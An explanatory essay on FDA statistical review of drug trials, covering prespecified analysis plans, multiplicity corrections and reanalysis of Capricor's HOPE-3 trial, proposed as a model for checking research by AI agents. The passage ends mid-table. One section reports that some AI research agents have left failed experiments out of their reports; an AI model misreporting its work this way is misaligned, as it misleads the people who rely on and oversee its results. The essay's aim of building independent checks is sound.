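# Independent statistical review in drug regulation as a model for checking AI research

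## What a statistical reviewer at a drug agency does

Before a company can sell a new medicine in the United States, it has to persuade the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that the medicine works and that its benefits outweigh its harms. The company, or sponsor, pays for the clinical trials, runs them, analyses the results and writes the reports. It also stands to gain or lose a great deal of money depending on the results. FDA therefore employs statisticians to re-examine the sponsor's analyses, usually using the sponsor's own data, and report in writing whether the results support its claims. These statistical reviewers run no trials themselves. Their methods are a candidate model for checking research done by AI systems because they are used to check experiments done by people with a stake in the result.

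### Trials, endpoints and p-values

Most of the evidence comes from randomised, blinded, placebo-controlled trials. In a randomised trial, patients are assigned at random, in practice by a computer-generated list, to get either the drug or a placebo, which is an inert copy of it. The groups then differ at the start only by luck, so a later difference too large to be luck is evidence that the drug had an effect. In a blinded trial, patients, and normally the doctors who assess them, do not know who is taking what, because their hopes and disappointment would otherwise affect the measurements. Unblinding is when the assignments are revealed.

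An endpoint is an outcome that a trial measures. FDA prefers clinical endpoints, which describe how patients feel, function or survive, but sometimes accepts a surrogate such as a blood count if there is good reason to think it predicts a clinical benefit. A trial may measure dozens of endpoints, but the sponsor names one in advance as the primary endpoint, which determines whether the trial succeeds.

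Suppose a sponsor randomises 200 patients with a skin disease, 100 to the drug and 100 to placebo, and the primary endpoint is clear skin at twelve weeks. Fifty patients on the drug reach it, compared with 35 on placebo. The estimated effect is 15 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1.5 to 28.5 points. Intervals calculated this way contain the true effect in about 95 trials out of 100, so these data are compatible with a large benefit or one that hardly matters. If the drug did nothing, the probability that chance alone would produce a gap at least this big in the drug's favour is about 0.016 (the one-sided p-value). This is below the usual one-sided threshold of 0.025, which corresponds to 0.05 when gaps in either direction count, so the trial succeeds.

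The trial succeeds narrowly. If two more placebo patients had ended with clear skin, the p-value would have been about 0.032 and the trial would have failed. A reviewer therefore has good reason to ask how the sponsor counted three patients who dropped out in week ten.

A type I error is the conclusion that an effect exists when there is none. The significance threshold sets how often this happens. At a threshold of 0.025, a sponsor testing a useless drug succeeds in one trial out of 40 on average. That rate holds for a single test chosen before anyone has seen results. It rises when the sponsor runs many tests and reports the best, which is why reviewers want a dated analysis plan.

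### From application to decision

A drug's sponsor starts talking with the agency years before it applies for approval. FDA's *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026), a draft guidance for sponsors, asks them to discuss their plans for proving effectiveness with the agency by the end of phase 2, the mid-sized trials used to look for a dose and a first sign of benefit. Phase 3 trials follow, which are larger and meant to establish whether the drug works. The sponsor then submits a new drug application or, for products such as vaccines and cell therapies, a biologics license application. The application contains the trial protocols, study reports, data sets, manufacturing details and proposed label. FDA takes 60 days to decide whether it is complete enough to review. For a novel drug, FDA then aims to decide on approval within ten months,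 or six if the drug has priority status.

A team of specialists divides the work. The medical reviewer, a physician, considers whether the endpoint matters to patients, whether the benefit is large enough to care about, and what harm the drug does. The statistical reviewer considers whether the trials show the effect that the sponsor reports. Their roles overlap in places, since a statistician can hardly assess an endpoint without knowing what the physicians think of it.

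FDA's *Biostatistics New Drug Application Review Template* (2005) sets out the statistician's part heading by heading. The reviewer lists all the relevant studies in the programme, picks those that need a full review and explains the choice. For each of these the reviewer:

- identifies the data sets used and assesses their quality and integrity;
- looks for features of the design that could bias the result;
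- tabulates dropouts, the reasons for them and violations of the protocol, and compares the groups as they stood at the start;
- describes the sponsor's statistical method and any alternative that the reviewer used, with reasons;
- explains each difference between the sponsor's conclusions and the reviewer's own.

The review then reports results by sex, race and age. The assessment includes well-controlled studies that found no effect as well as those that found one. The template gives examples of common problems, such as a broken blind, unplanned looks at the data partway through the trial, poor estimates for missing values and a primary endpoint changed during the trial. A more senior statistician checks and signs the review.

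The statistical reviewer can write that the evidence is weak and call for another study, but the review template excludes any recommendation to approve or refuse the drug. A senior official makes that decision and must also weigh safety and medical need. This lets statisticians report that a trial failed without having to decide whether dying patients should be allowed to take the drug.

Statistical reviewers can be overruled, so it matters whether their objections are written down. FDA has been moving from separate reviews by each discipline to one integrated document. According to FDA's summary of an October 2020 workshop, the agency committed to including unresolved disagreements and formal dissents in that document. Outside participants were not fully reassured. A reviewer might doubt a sponsor's explanation for missing data without dissenting from the decision, and that doubt could be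 left out of the record.

In difficult cases FDA can convene an advisory committee, a panel of outside experts who discuss the evidence in public and usually vote. FDA considers the advice but need not follow it. For example, FDA (2026) prepared a briefing document for a meeting on 29 July 2026 about deramiocel, Capricor's cell therapy for heart disease in boys and men with Duchenne muscular dystrophy, an inherited muscle-wasting disease. Capricor's first application relied on a phase 2 trial and its open-label extension, in which everyone knew they were getting the treatment. FDA formally refused the application in its present form by issuing a complete response letter, citing a lack of substantial evidence and an unfavourable balance of benefit and risk. A sponsor can respond to such a letter with more evidence, and Capricor submitted a phase 3 trial, HOPE-3. FDA asked the committee whether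 that trial supplied the missing evidence. The agency's own reviewers had already concluded that HOPE-3 missed its prespecified endpoints and that Capricor had changed its analysis plan after the blinded part of the trial ended.

### "Substantial evidence" and the second trial

The standard that Capricor first failed to meet comes from the Kefauver-Harris Amendments of 1962. Federal law had required accurate labels since 1906 and evidence of safety since 1938. The amendments also required sponsors to establish effectiveness by "substantial evidence" from "adequate and well-controlled investigations". That evidence must allow qualified experts to conclude "fairly and responsibly" that the drug has the effect its label claims. Under FDA's regulations, an adequate and well-controlled investigation has a suitable control group, a sound way of selecting patients and assigning them to treatment,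 measures against bias, a reliable way of assessing response, and a proper analysis.

The law doesn't specify a p-value or a number of trials. *A Bureaucratic Theory of Statistics* (2025) points out that the FDA and drug companies nevertheless came to interpret its standard as two randomised trials, each significant at 0.05.

Requiring two trials reduces the chance that a useless drug passes by luck. At a one-sided threshold of 0.025, such a drug passes one trial with probability 0.025 and two independent trials with probability 0.025 × 0.025 = 0.000625, or about one in 1,600. A single trial held to a threshold of 0.000625 would protect equally well against luck, but less well against a flaw in the trial itself, such as a poor measuring scale or a blind that patients can see through, because the flaw would affect the results from every patient. In its draft guidance, FDA similarly notes that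 identical trials can share a bias and that two trials of different design may be more persuasive.

Robertson and Jaki (2025), in *Optimal weighted tests for replication studies and the two-trials rule*, reanalyse part of a two-trial application for Bepreve, an eye drop for the itching of allergic conjunctivitis. The sponsor ran two trials of the same design, one at a single centre and one at several, and exposed patients to an allergen under controlled conditions. Each trial compared two strengths of the drop with a control on both itching and redness. At one visit, seven minutes after exposure, both strengths were significantly better than the control on itching in both trials. On redness, one strength was significantly better in the second trial but narrowly missed significance in the first, after correction for the number of comparisons. Someone who saw only the second trial would have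 concluded that this strength had an effect on redness, which the two trials together do not support.

A second trial is more useful when fewer of the drugs being tested work. If 100 of 1,000 candidates work, and each trial detects a working drug 90% of the time and passes an ineffective one 2.5% of the time, one trial each yields 90 true successes and about 22 false ones. A fifth of the drugs that pass are therefore useless. Requiring two successful trials leaves 81 true successes and, on average, fewer than one false one, though the nine additional working drugs rejected are a real loss. If 500 of the 1,000 work, one trial each yields 450 true successes and 12 or 13 false ones. Under 3% of the drugs that pass are then useless, so a second trial has much less to remove.

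### The one-trial route in 2026

FDA's leadership now argues, in effect, that drug development has come to resemble the second case. Congress had opened the door in 1997 by allowing the agency to accept one adequate and well-controlled trial together with confirmatory evidence. In February 2026 Vinay Prasad, then head of FDA's biologics centre, and Martin Makary, then commissioner, announced that this would become the default. Prasad and Makary (2026), in *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval*, accept the arithmetic: for inert substances, a second trial cuts false positives from 250 in 10,000 to 6. Their reply is that sponsors seldom test inert substances any more, because they understand the mechanism and can watch biological markers change. They also put the cost of a pivotal trial, one on which approval rests, at $30 million to $150 million. (*From Signal to Certainty*,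 which makes the case for more than one trial in chronic lung disease, has a lower median of about $19 million.)

Prasad and Makary add that two badly designed trials can mislead as easily as one. That is true, but it is a reason to require good trials and has little bearing on how many to require. Their point about prior knowledge is better, though it will hold for only some drugs.

FDA's switch to a single pivotal trial as the default was a smaller change in practice than it sounded. *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals* (Narayan, Irvin and colleagues, 2026) counted the trials behind each novel drug approved from 2016 to 2024. The share of approvals that rested on three or more trials fell from 59.1% in 2016 to 5.6% in 2024, when 69.4% rested on one. Cancer and rare-disease drugs already tended to be approved on a single trial, so, as AJMC noted, the new default matters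 most for common diseases. Former officials complained more about the process. The former commissioner Robert Califf, quoted in *Experts react to FDA's shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs* (Al-Faruque, 2026), found the factors listed in the article setting out the policy reasonable but thought the article too short for that purpose. Richard Pazdur, who had briefly led FDA's drug centre, gave the shift and the way the agency announced it as one reason for leaving.

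The draft guidance, released in June, describes two ways to rely on one trial. A sponsor can pair an adequate trial with strong confirmatory evidence, generally from trials in a closely related disease or of similar drugs. Or the sponsor can run a single "highly persuasive" trial, with an important endpoint such as death, consistent secondary results and little missing data, and support it with early-phase findings. Where prior evidence for the drug is thin, FDA warns that the usual significance threshold of 0.025 may be too lenient for a lone trial. Its staff may still recommend a second trial, for instance when the first left out age groups that will use the drug. For severe or rare diseases with few treatments, the agency may accept a looser threshold if the sponsor and FDA agree on it beforehand.

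The position is still unsettled. The guidance is a draft and binds nobody. A month after it appeared, the deramiocel briefing document cited it but still stated that substantial evidence "generally requires at least two" such investigations. Makary no longer runs the agency, and Gardner (2026) reported the latest change in leadership on 1 December in *Sara Brenner again tapped to lead FDA as ‘acting’ commissioner*. A sponsor planning a trial today would be wise to get FDA's answer in writing. With one trial, there is no second result to expose a mistake in the first, so more depends on the statistical review.

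### What a journal referee sees

Scientists already check one another through journal peer review, but it is a much weaker check than FDA's statistical review. A journal referee usually receives a finished manuscript and perhaps a supplement, is typically unpaid, spends some hours on the review, and rarely reruns anything. If the authors tried six analyses and wrote up one, the manuscript may contain no sign of the other five. A statistical reviewer at FDA has the protocol, the analysis plan and the data, knows about the sponsor's other trials, and can send questions that the sponsor must answer to get a decision. If FDA refuses approval, the sponsor cannot lawfully sell the drug in the United States, whereas authors whose paper is rejected can submit it to another journal.

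Readers of research by AI systems currently receive roughly what a referee receives, a paper. An AI research agent, which is an AI system that chooses, runs and reports experiments with little human direction, may write a fluent paper, and it can run more experiments in a night than a drug company runs trials in a decade. At a threshold of 0.025, 400 tests of worthless ideas will produce about ten apparent successes. An agent can write up the best of them without being dishonest, though some agents have also left failures out of their reports. *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts* (2026) tests the statistical side of the problem by applying decision rules to simulated drug trials and online experiments. None of the shortcut rules could be shown to keep false approvals within 5%, while every rule that properly allowed for adapting to the data passed. Someone who has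 only the agent's paper cannot tell which kind of rule the agent followed.

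## Fixing the endpoint and the analysis before the results are seen

A statistical reviewer, unlike a reader of an AI agent's paper, can usually tell what decision rule the sponsor meant to follow, because the sponsor had to write it down and date it. Before the trial begins, the sponsor completes a protocol that describes the design and the main features of the analysis. The statistical analysis plan gives the technical detail and often comes later, but the sponsor should finish it before unblinding.

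The standard reference for both documents is ICH E9, a guideline that harmonises statistical practice for applications in Europe, Japan and the United States. The European Medicines Agency published it as *Statistical Principles for Clinical Trials* (1998), and the FDA published it as *E9 Statistical Principles for Clinical Trials* (1998).

### What the plan has to settle

In the skin-disease trial from the previous section, 50 of 100 patients on the drug and 35 of 100 on placebo had clear skin at twelve weeks. "Clear skin at twelve weeks" is not a complete endpoint because it doesn't specify, for example, whether one remaining patch counts as clear or whether a visit in week thirteen counts as week twelve. EMA similarly notes that the word "mortality" alone does not define an endpoint, since a sponsor might compare the proportions alive on a fixed date or the whole pattern of survival times.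 Cut-offs should also be fixed in advance, because someone who has seen the results can easily choose one that makes the drug look better.

The sponsor must also specify in the plan which patients each analysis will include. Under the intention-to-treat principle, the main analysis normally includes, as nearly as possible, everyone who was randomised, in the group they were assigned to, even if they stopped taking the drug. Removing patients after randomisation can make the groups less comparable. If the drug causes nausea and the frailest patients stop taking it, an analysis of only those who finished the course compares the hardier patients in the drug group with nearly all of the placebo group. Sponsors usually run a second analysis on the patients who followed the protocol, and they must define that set before unblinding too.

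(The caution reverses when a sponsor wants to show that a new drug is no worse than an old one. Patients who abandon treatment tend to make the two groups look alike, which is what the sponsor hopes to find.)

The sponsor also specifies the statistical model in advance, including which baseline characteristics it adjusts for, whether it uses raw measurements or their logarithms, and whether the test is one-sided or two-sided. EMA advises against adjusting the main analysis for anything measured after randomisation, because the drug may have changed it. EMA recommends no universal method for handling missing values. The sponsor picks one in advance, explains the choice, and then runs a sensitivity analysis, which repeats the analysis under other reasonable assumptions to see whether the conclusion holds.

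### Dropouts, other drugs and the estimand

Suppose that some patients in the skin trial also used a steroid cream. Of the 50 patients on the drug whose skin cleared, 4 had used the cream; of the 35 on placebo whose skin cleared, 10 had. If the plan counts every patient whose skin cleared as a success, the comparison stays at 50 against 35, a gap of 15 percentage points with a one-sided p-value of 0.016. If the plan counts anyone who used the cream as a failure, the comparison becomes 46 against 25, a gap of 21 points with a p-value of about 0.001.

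Both analyses are legitimate, but they measure different things. The first measures how patients fare after starting the drug, whatever else they go on to use, and the second measures how often the drug clears skin on its own. A sponsor who could choose between them after seeing both results would have reason to pick the one that made the drug look better.

EMA's *ICH E9 (R1) addendum on estimands and sensitivity analysis in clinical trials* (2020) asks sponsors to choose the question first. An estimand is a precise description of the treatment effect that a trial is meant to estimate. It specifies the treatments, the patients, the variable measured in each patient, and the summary that compares the groups, such as a difference in proportions. It also specifies what to do about intercurrent events, which are events after the start of treatment that change what later measurements mean or stop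 them from existing. Using another drug is one, and so is death. The addendum describes five strategies:

- A treatment policy strategy uses the measurement regardless of the event, as in the first count above. It cannot handle death, after which there is nothing to measure.
- A composite strategy makes the event part of the outcome, as when use of the cream counts as failure.
- A hypothetical strategy estimates what the measurement would have been without the event, for instance if no steroid cream had been available.
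- A while-on-treatment strategy uses measurements up to the event, such as a dying patient's symptoms until death.
- A principal stratum strategy restricts the question to patients who would, or would not, have the event, such as those able to tolerate the drug.

The last of these is easy to get wrong because nobody can observe which placebo patients would have tolerated the drug. Comparing patients who stayed on the drug with patients who stayed on placebo does not solve the problem, because the two groups may be different kinds of people. Hypothetical strategies also need care. EMA accepts that the effect without rescue medication may be an important question, but sees limited interest in the effect if patients who quit over side effects had continued, since being unable to tolerate a drug is itself a poor result.

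Intercurrent events are different from missing data. A patient who stops the drug but still attends the clinic has had an intercurrent event but has no missing data, while one who moves away and never returns does have missing data. The case report may list a patient as "lost to follow-up" when they left because the drug wasn't working, so EMA advises sponsors to plan how they will record why patients leave.

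Fixing the estimand also limits what counts as a sensitivity analysis. Under the addendum, a sensitivity analysis keeps the same estimand and varies the assumptions behind the estimate. Moving from 15 points to 21 in the skin trial would not qualify, because it changes the question.

### What several tests do to the error rate

With one primary endpoint and one analysis, a useless drug has a 5% chance of producing a significant difference in either direction. With k independent tests, each has a 0.95 chance of avoiding a false positive, so the chance that all of them avoid it is 0.95 multiplied by itself k times. The chance of at least one false positive is therefore

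1 − 0.95^k

which is 23% for 5 tests, 40% for 10 and 64% for 20.

FDA's *Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (2022) gives lower figures because FDA counts only errors in the drug's favour, at 2.5% a test: about 5% for two endpoints, 7% for three and 22% for ten. Real endpoints are also seldom independent. Patients who itch less tend to sleep better, for example, and such correlation usually reduces the inflation without removing it. But endpoints are only one source of extra tests. A sponsor who can choose among three doses, two time points and four endpoints has 24 chances of a success.

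Some designs avoid the problem by requiring a drug to succeed on every one of several endpoints, so extra endpoints give it no extra chances to succeed. FDA gives the example of migraine, where one accepted approach requires a drug to relieve both the pain and the patient's most bothersome other symptom. These designs are more likely to miss a drug that works. If a trial has an 80% chance of detecting each of two independent effects, it has only a 64% chance of detecting both. FDA does not let sponsors compensate by loosening the significance threshold for each test to 0.06 or 0.07.

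Another way is to merge several outcomes into one composite endpoint and test it once. This can mislead when the outcomes differ in importance. In RENAAL, a trial in diabetic kidney disease, the primary endpoint was the first occurrence of a doubling of serum creatinine (a blood marker of kidney function), end-stage kidney disease or death. Just over half of the first events were creatinine doublings, and 29% were deaths. A reviewer has to look at the components before judging how much a benefit on the composite matters to patients.

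### Three corrections on one set of p-values

When a sponsor wants to claim effects on several endpoints separately, the plan has to either divide the permitted 5% among the endpoints or set the order in which they are tested. Suppose the skin trial tests four endpoints and gets the two-sided p-values below. Each cell shows the threshold the p-value had to fall below.

| Endpoint, in planned order | p-value | Bonferroni | Holm | Fixed sequence |
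|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear skin | 0.032 | fails (0.0125) | fails (0.025) | passes (0.05) |
| Itch | 0.004 | passes (0.0125) | passes (0.0125) | passes (0.05) |
| Sleep | 0.015 | fails (0.0125) | passes (0.0167) | passes (0.05) |
| Quality of life | 0.20 | fails (0.0125) | not tested | fails (0.05) |

Bonferroni's method divides 0.05 by the number of tests, so each of the four endpoints is tested at 0.0125, and only itch meets that threshold. The method keeps the chance of at least one false positive at or below 0.05, however the endpoints are correlated.

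Holm's method first compares the smallest p-value, for itch, with the same 0.0125, and itch passes. It then compares the next smallest, for sleep, with 0.05 divided by the three remaining endpoints, or 0.0167, and sleep passes too. Clear skin fails at the next threshold, 0.05 divided by two, so testing stops. The threshold can rise after itch passes whether or not the effect on itch is real. If it is real, only three endpoints can still yield a false positive, and they can share the whole 0.05. If it isn't, the trial has already made a type I error, and another one does not raise the chance of making at least one.

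Fixed-sequence testing evaluates each endpoint at the full 0.05 level, in an order set beforehand, and stops at the first failure. Clear skin, itch and sleep all pass. The method controls the error rate because a false claim requires the first endpoint the drug doesn't affect to pass, which happens at most 5% of the time. It allows more claims when the sponsor guesses the order well. If the sponsor had put quality of life first, the same data would have supported no claims.

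The same results therefore support anywhere from zero to three successes, depending on the method and the order of testing, which is the practical reason for requiring the plan to specify both. FDA doesn't generally recommend one method over another. It also describes more complex methods, in which a successful endpoint's share of the 0.05 significance level passes to other endpoints under rules set in advance. Exploratory endpoints need no correction because sponsors don't generally use them to support a conclusion.

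### Why a failed primary endpoint takes the others with it

If two more placebo patients had ended with clear skin, the two-sided p-value for the primary endpoint would have been about 0.064. Testing would have stopped there under the fixed sequence, and the sponsor could have claimed nothing about itch, even though the p-value for itch was 0.004.

Many people find this perverse, and the objection has some merit. Missing the primary endpoint doesn't change how little the patients itched, and a gap that large would still be surprising if the drug did nothing. But counting that result as a success removes the limit on the chance of a false claim across the whole procedure. Suppose the drug is useless and the four endpoints are independent. A sponsor who tests the secondary endpoints only after a success on the primary makes a false claim at most 5% of the time, but one who tests them at 0.05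 regardless of the primary result makes at least one false claim 1 − 0.95^4 of the time, or 18.5%.

Itch would have met even Bonferroni's threshold of 0.0125, and FDA concedes the same about the second endpoint in its own example, where the first endpoint has a p-value of 0.59 and the second 0.001. But a sponsor who can fall back on Bonferroni after failing the fixed sequence gets two attempts. For a useless drug with four independent endpoints, the chance of a false claim is then 5% from the first attempt plus about 3.5% from the second, or about 8.5% in total.

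A sponsor who worries about this can split the 0.05 significance level between the endpoints in advance, for example by allotting 0.04 to clear skin and 0.01 to itch. The original primary result of p = 0.032 would still pass, and if it had been p = 0.064 instead, the claim on itch would have stood at p = 0.004. The drawback is a stricter test of the main endpoint. Without such a plan, a striking secondary result after a failed primary is a reason to run another trial.

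### Looking at the data before the end

A sponsor also gets extra chances of a positive result by testing the data more than once during a trial. An interim analysis compares the groups while the trial is still running, so that the trial can stop early if the drug clearly works, clearly doesn't or does harm. If the sponsor tests at the 0.05 level halfway through and again at the end, a useless drug passes at least one of the tests about 8.3% of the time. This is lower than the 9.75% for two independent tests because the final analysis includes the first half's data. With five evenly spaced tests, the figure is about 14%.

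Alpha spending divides the permitted 5%, called alpha, among the analyses made during a trial. A widely used rule, named after O'Brien and Fleming, allots very little of it to early analyses. With one look at the halfway point, the trial stops for success only if the p-value is below about 0.003, and the final test then uses a threshold of 0.049. Pocock's rule uses the same threshold at both looks, about 0.029, which makes it easier to stop early but harder to succeed at the final test.

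Suppose that halfway through the skin trial, 26 of 50 patients on the drug and 17 of 50 on placebo have clear skin. The p-value is 0.069, so the trial continues under either rule. At the end it is 0.032, as before. The drug passes under the O'Brien–Fleming rule but fails under Pocock's, which makes it easier to stop early and so sets a stricter threshold at the end. If the sponsor could choose the rule after seeing the results, the chance of a false positive would rise, as it does when a sponsor tests twice without correction.

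A spending function can also allow interim analyses at unplanned times. The plan fixes how much of the error budget is available once a given share of the data has arrived, and that amount determines the thresholds. The EMA accepts flexible schedules if the protocol describes what will govern them.

In many trials, an independent data monitoring committee sees the unblinded results at an interim analysis and advises the sponsor to continue, modify or stop the trial. The staff running the trial should learn only the decision, because a doctor who hears that the drug is doing well may recruit different patients or rate a patient's borderline skin more generously. Under EMA's guideline, most trials should run to their planned size rather than stop early. If a sponsor carries out an unplanned interim analysis, the study report must explain why, how far it broke the blind, and how much bias it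 may have introduced.

### Getting the agency's agreement, and what silence is worth

A sponsor can write an excellent plan and still find, years later, that FDA objects to the endpoint. Early meetings with the agency reduce that risk, and a sponsor that wants a more definite answer can request a special protocol assessment.

FDA's *Special Protocol Assessment* (2018) sets out the procedure. The sponsor normally meets with FDA, then submits one complete protocol, including the planned statistical analysis, along with specific questions. A trial that has already begun does not qualify. FDA aims to reply within 45 days and either agrees or explains why not. A sponsor without an agreement may still run the trial, since FDA will judge the data either way.

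An agreement covers the critical elements of the design, such as who may enter the trial, the dose, the endpoints and the main analyses, but not every line of the protocol. It doesn't guarantee approval, and agreement on one trial's design doesn't mean that FDA thinks one trial will be enough.

Within those limits, an agreement largely binds FDA. After the trial starts, FDA can change it only with the sponsor's written consent, or if the director of the reviewing division finds a substantial scientific issue essential to judging safety or effectiveness. From 1997 to 2016, FDA's drug centre made more than 1,000 such agreements and rescinded fewer than 1% of them. But FDA is not bound if the sponsor changes the endpoint or the population on its own.

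Even so, the word "agreement" has caused some discomfort. Pink Sheet's *FDA Says "Agreement" Does Not Have To Be Holy Grail* (2009) reported that the programme's next renewal might play the word down. Amarin later lost its agreement for its ANCHOR trial. According to Pink Sheet, FDA had made clear that it no longer accepted triglyceride levels as a surrogate for cardiovascular risk. The exception exists for cases like Amarin's, because a trial can follow its plan faithfully and still measure something that is no longer persuasive.

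FDA does not have to approve an analysis plan, so a sponsor that files one and hears nothing has no assurance that FDA will accept it. Rao (2026), in *The FDA AdComm Reboot*, notes that FDA did not object when Capricor filed versions of its plan for deramiocel, but later rejected the changes. Rao adds that comments on a filed plan can take six months or more. This is hard on small companies, but if silence counted as consent, sponsors would have a reason to file many versions and hope FDA failed to object to one. Rao advises sponsors to document the scientific reason for any major change, seek FDA's view, and run the analysis under the old plan before applying, since FDA may well run it too.

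### When a plan may still change

Trials run for years and something usually goes wrong. A scanner breaks, a clinic misreads the entry criteria, or more patients than expected miss the final visit. ICH E9 therefore allows a sponsor to refine the plan until unblinding. Between the last patient's last observation and unblinding, statisticians can do a blind review, checking the data without knowing which treatment each patient received. EMA lists decisions they may make at this stage, including which patients or values to exclude, how to define outliers, and whether to add an important covariate that other research has recently identified.

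Changes to the main features of the analysis need a formal protocol amendment, and smaller ones can go into an updated plan. The sponsor should record when it finalised the plan and when it broke the blind. EMA says that redefining the primary endpoint after that point is "almost always" unacceptable, because the resulting bias is hard to assess.

There is a good statistical reason for making unblinding the deadline. In the skin trial, a blinded statistician sees that 85 of 200 patients have clear skin and that three dropped out in week ten, but not which groups they belonged to. If the drug has no effect, each patient would have had the same results in either group, and the labels "drug" and "placebo" are randomly assigned to those results. Whatever analysis the statistician chooses after seeing the pooled data, this random assignment will produce a significant difference no more than 5%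 of the time, so the choice can't be biased towards the drug, even if it is a poor one.

The argument fails if the pooled data reveal which patients received the drug, and side effects can reveal this even if the drug doesn't work. In Capricor's phase 3 trial, FDA reported hypersensitivity reactions in 42% of patients on deramiocel and 15% on placebo. If the groups were of equal size, a patient with a reaction had about a 74% chance of being on the drug, and a patient without one had about a 41% chance. Comparing patients who had reactions with those who didn't would show roughly a third of any true difference between drug and placebo, provided that the reaction itself did not affect the outcome. In a small trial this comparison would be noisy, but it could still help someone choose among several candidate endpoints, even if they did not realise they were using it.

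FDA also pointed out that data from the trial's open-label extension could have made the original assignments easier to guess. Laboratory results can also reveal assignments, so EMA suggests hiding the most revealing ones from investigators and the relevant sponsor staff. EMA also bars anyone involved in an unblinded interim analysis from taking part in the blind review or in changes to the plan, and asks for "special care" where treatment effects may show in the data.

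FDA's deadline for settling statistical methods may now be earlier than E9's. In the deramiocel briefing document, FDA stated that a sponsor must do this before the study is complete as well as before unblinding, whereas E9 places the blind review after the last observation. A sponsor who leaves important choices to the blind review therefore takes a risk, even if nobody has opened the treatment codes. A reviewer who finds a late change should check not only the date on the plan but also what the people who made the change could see at the time, including side effects, laboratory values and extension data.

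## Rerunning the sponsor's analysis from patient records

A reviewer can learn from a dated plan which analysis should count, but not its result. The sponsor's study report gives the result, and FDA's statisticians usually compute it themselves as well, using patient-level data (a set of records for each participant). They can then change one assumption at a time and see whether the conclusion holds.

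### From a clinic visit to a p-value

For trials that started after December 2016, FDA requires sponsors to submit their data in standard formats, most of them written by the Clinical Data Interchange Standards Consortium (CDISC), a non-profit. The Study Data Tabulation Model (SDTM) covers the data the clinics collected. It has separate tables for categories such as demographics, doses and side effects, with a row for each observation. The Analysis Data Model (ADaM) covers the data the statisticians derived from those tables, such as each patient's change from baseline and markers showing which analyses include the patient. A definition file gives the origin of each variable. FDA also asks for the programs that built the analysis data and produced the main results.

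With both layers, a reviewer can trace a result backwards. Suppose that in the skin-disease trial from the earlier sections, the analysis data count patient 117 as clear at week twelve. The tabulation data show that the examination took place on day 88, in week thirteen, and that the doctor noted one remaining patch. The plan should specify whether this patient counts as a success. If it doesn't, the reviewer has found a choice that somebody made outside the plan, and can count how many other patients it affected.

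The rerun goes roughly in this order. The reviewer:

1. counts the patients randomised, treated and analysed, and accounts for everyone missing;
2. rebuilds the primary endpoint from the tabulation data and compares it with the sponsor's version;
3. runs the planned model and tries to reproduce the sponsor's estimate, confidence interval and p-value;
4. varies the assumptions, such as the treatment of missing values, the patients included and the terms in the model.

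If the numbers don't match, the reviewer sends the sponsor an information request. The cause may be a mistake, a software default or a step that nobody wrote down. *Clinical Overview* (Young, 2026), the slides that FDA's reviewers presented on deramiocel, lists seven such exchanges with Capricor between March and June 2026. Capricor included the code for its efficacy analyses in its reply of 1 May, ten weeks after it resubmitted its application.

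When reviewers vary the assumptions, they often check how wrong the sponsor would have to be for the trial's result to change. Statisticians call this a tipping-point analysis. Suppose the three patients who dropped out of the skin trial were all on placebo and the sponsor counted them as failures. If one of them actually ended up with clear skin, the trial still passes, with a one-sided p-value of 0.023, but if two did, it fails. Physicians help judge whether two out of three is plausible.

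A rerun checks what the sponsor did with the records, but can't establish that the records are true. If a nurse wrote "clear" for a patient who never came, every data set built from that record will contain the error. FDA therefore also sends inspectors to sponsors and clinics. They compare the submitted data with source records, such as hospital charts and laboratory printouts, and read the audit trails, which are logs of who entered or changed each value and when. They can visit only a sample of sites. For deramiocel, FDA assigned inspections of the sponsor, Capricor, and of one American clinic that had taken part in both randomised trials of the treatment in Duchenne patients.

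European assessors have mostly worked from the sponsor's study report, with its tables and listings. If they want another analysis, they normally ask the sponsor to run it. They can request the underlying data, and EMA coordinates inspections, but routine reanalysis has not been part of the system. In September 2022 EMA began a pilot in which companies could volunteer patient-level data with their applications, and it planned to include about ten applications over two years. In 2025 EMA still had no general requirement to submit such data. The European arrangement saves a great deal of work, but assessors have to know which analyses to ask for and then rely on the sponsor's results.

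### HOPE-3 and its plans

Capricor's phase 3 trial, HOPE-3, is a good example of what a rerun adds, because both sides published their numbers. Capricor randomised 106 boys and young men with Duchenne muscular dystrophy, 54 to deramiocel and 52 to placebo. Infusions were scheduled every three months for a year. The patients' average age was 15, and 85% could no longer walk.

The primary endpoint was the change in arm function after twelve months. A clinician scores arm function from 0 to 42 by watching the patient attempt 22 tasks with the shoulder, elbow and hand. FDA accepts that a change of one point matters to patients. The key secondary endpoint was the change in left ventricular ejection fraction, the share of its blood that the heart's main pumping chamber pushes out with each beat, measured by MRI.

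| Date | Event or plan version | Main change to the analysis |
|---|---|---|
| 22 June 2022 | First patient's first visit | |
| 19 July 2022 | Version 1.1 | Original plan: change in arm score, in points |
| 21 August 2023 | Version 1.6 | New term for patients likely to decline slowly |
| 6 December 2023 | Version 1.7 | Worst observed score for patients who die or leave because of a side effect |
| 18 June 2025 | Last patient's last visit | |
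| 26 September 2025 | Version 2.0 | Percentage change in arm score instead of points |
| 24 November 2025 | Version 3.0 | Ranks for ejection fraction; removal of data collected after use of a prohibited medicine |
| 25 November 2025 | Unblinding | |
| 3 February 2026 | Study report | Further changes to both models |

Version 2.0 of the plan is dated 100 days after the last visit, and version 3.0 59 days after that. Both fall in the period when ICH E9 allows a blind review, though FDA wants sponsors to settle their methods before the study ends. FDA treated version 1.1 as the prespecified plan and the analyses under versions 2.0 and 3.0 as post hoc.

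Under version 1.1, the statisticians fit a mixed model for repeated measures, which uses each patient's scores at every visit to estimate the difference between the groups at month twelve, adjusting for the clinic and the baseline score. A patient who misses the last visit still contributes scores from earlier visits. The method relies on the assumption that missing scores are "missing at random", which means roughly that patients who left would have continued to score like others in their group with similar earlier scores.

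FDA ran this model and found that arm scores fell by 1.73 points on deramiocel and 2.39 on placebo. The difference of 0.66 points had a 95% confidence interval from −0.45 to 1.77 and a two-sided p-value of 0.24, so the trial missed its primary endpoint. In its study report, Capricor gave a p-value of 0.029 and declared success.

### Two placebo patients

FDA verified Capricor's p-value of 0.029 from the data and found no arithmetical error. It then ran each version of the plan twice, once with all the data as the clinics collected them and once with Capricor's rules for two placebo patients. The table gives the p-value for each analysis, with the estimated benefit in brackets.

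| Plan and endpoint | All data as collected | Two placebo patients' data changed |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.1, change in points | 0.24 (0.66 points) | 0.11 (0.92 points) |
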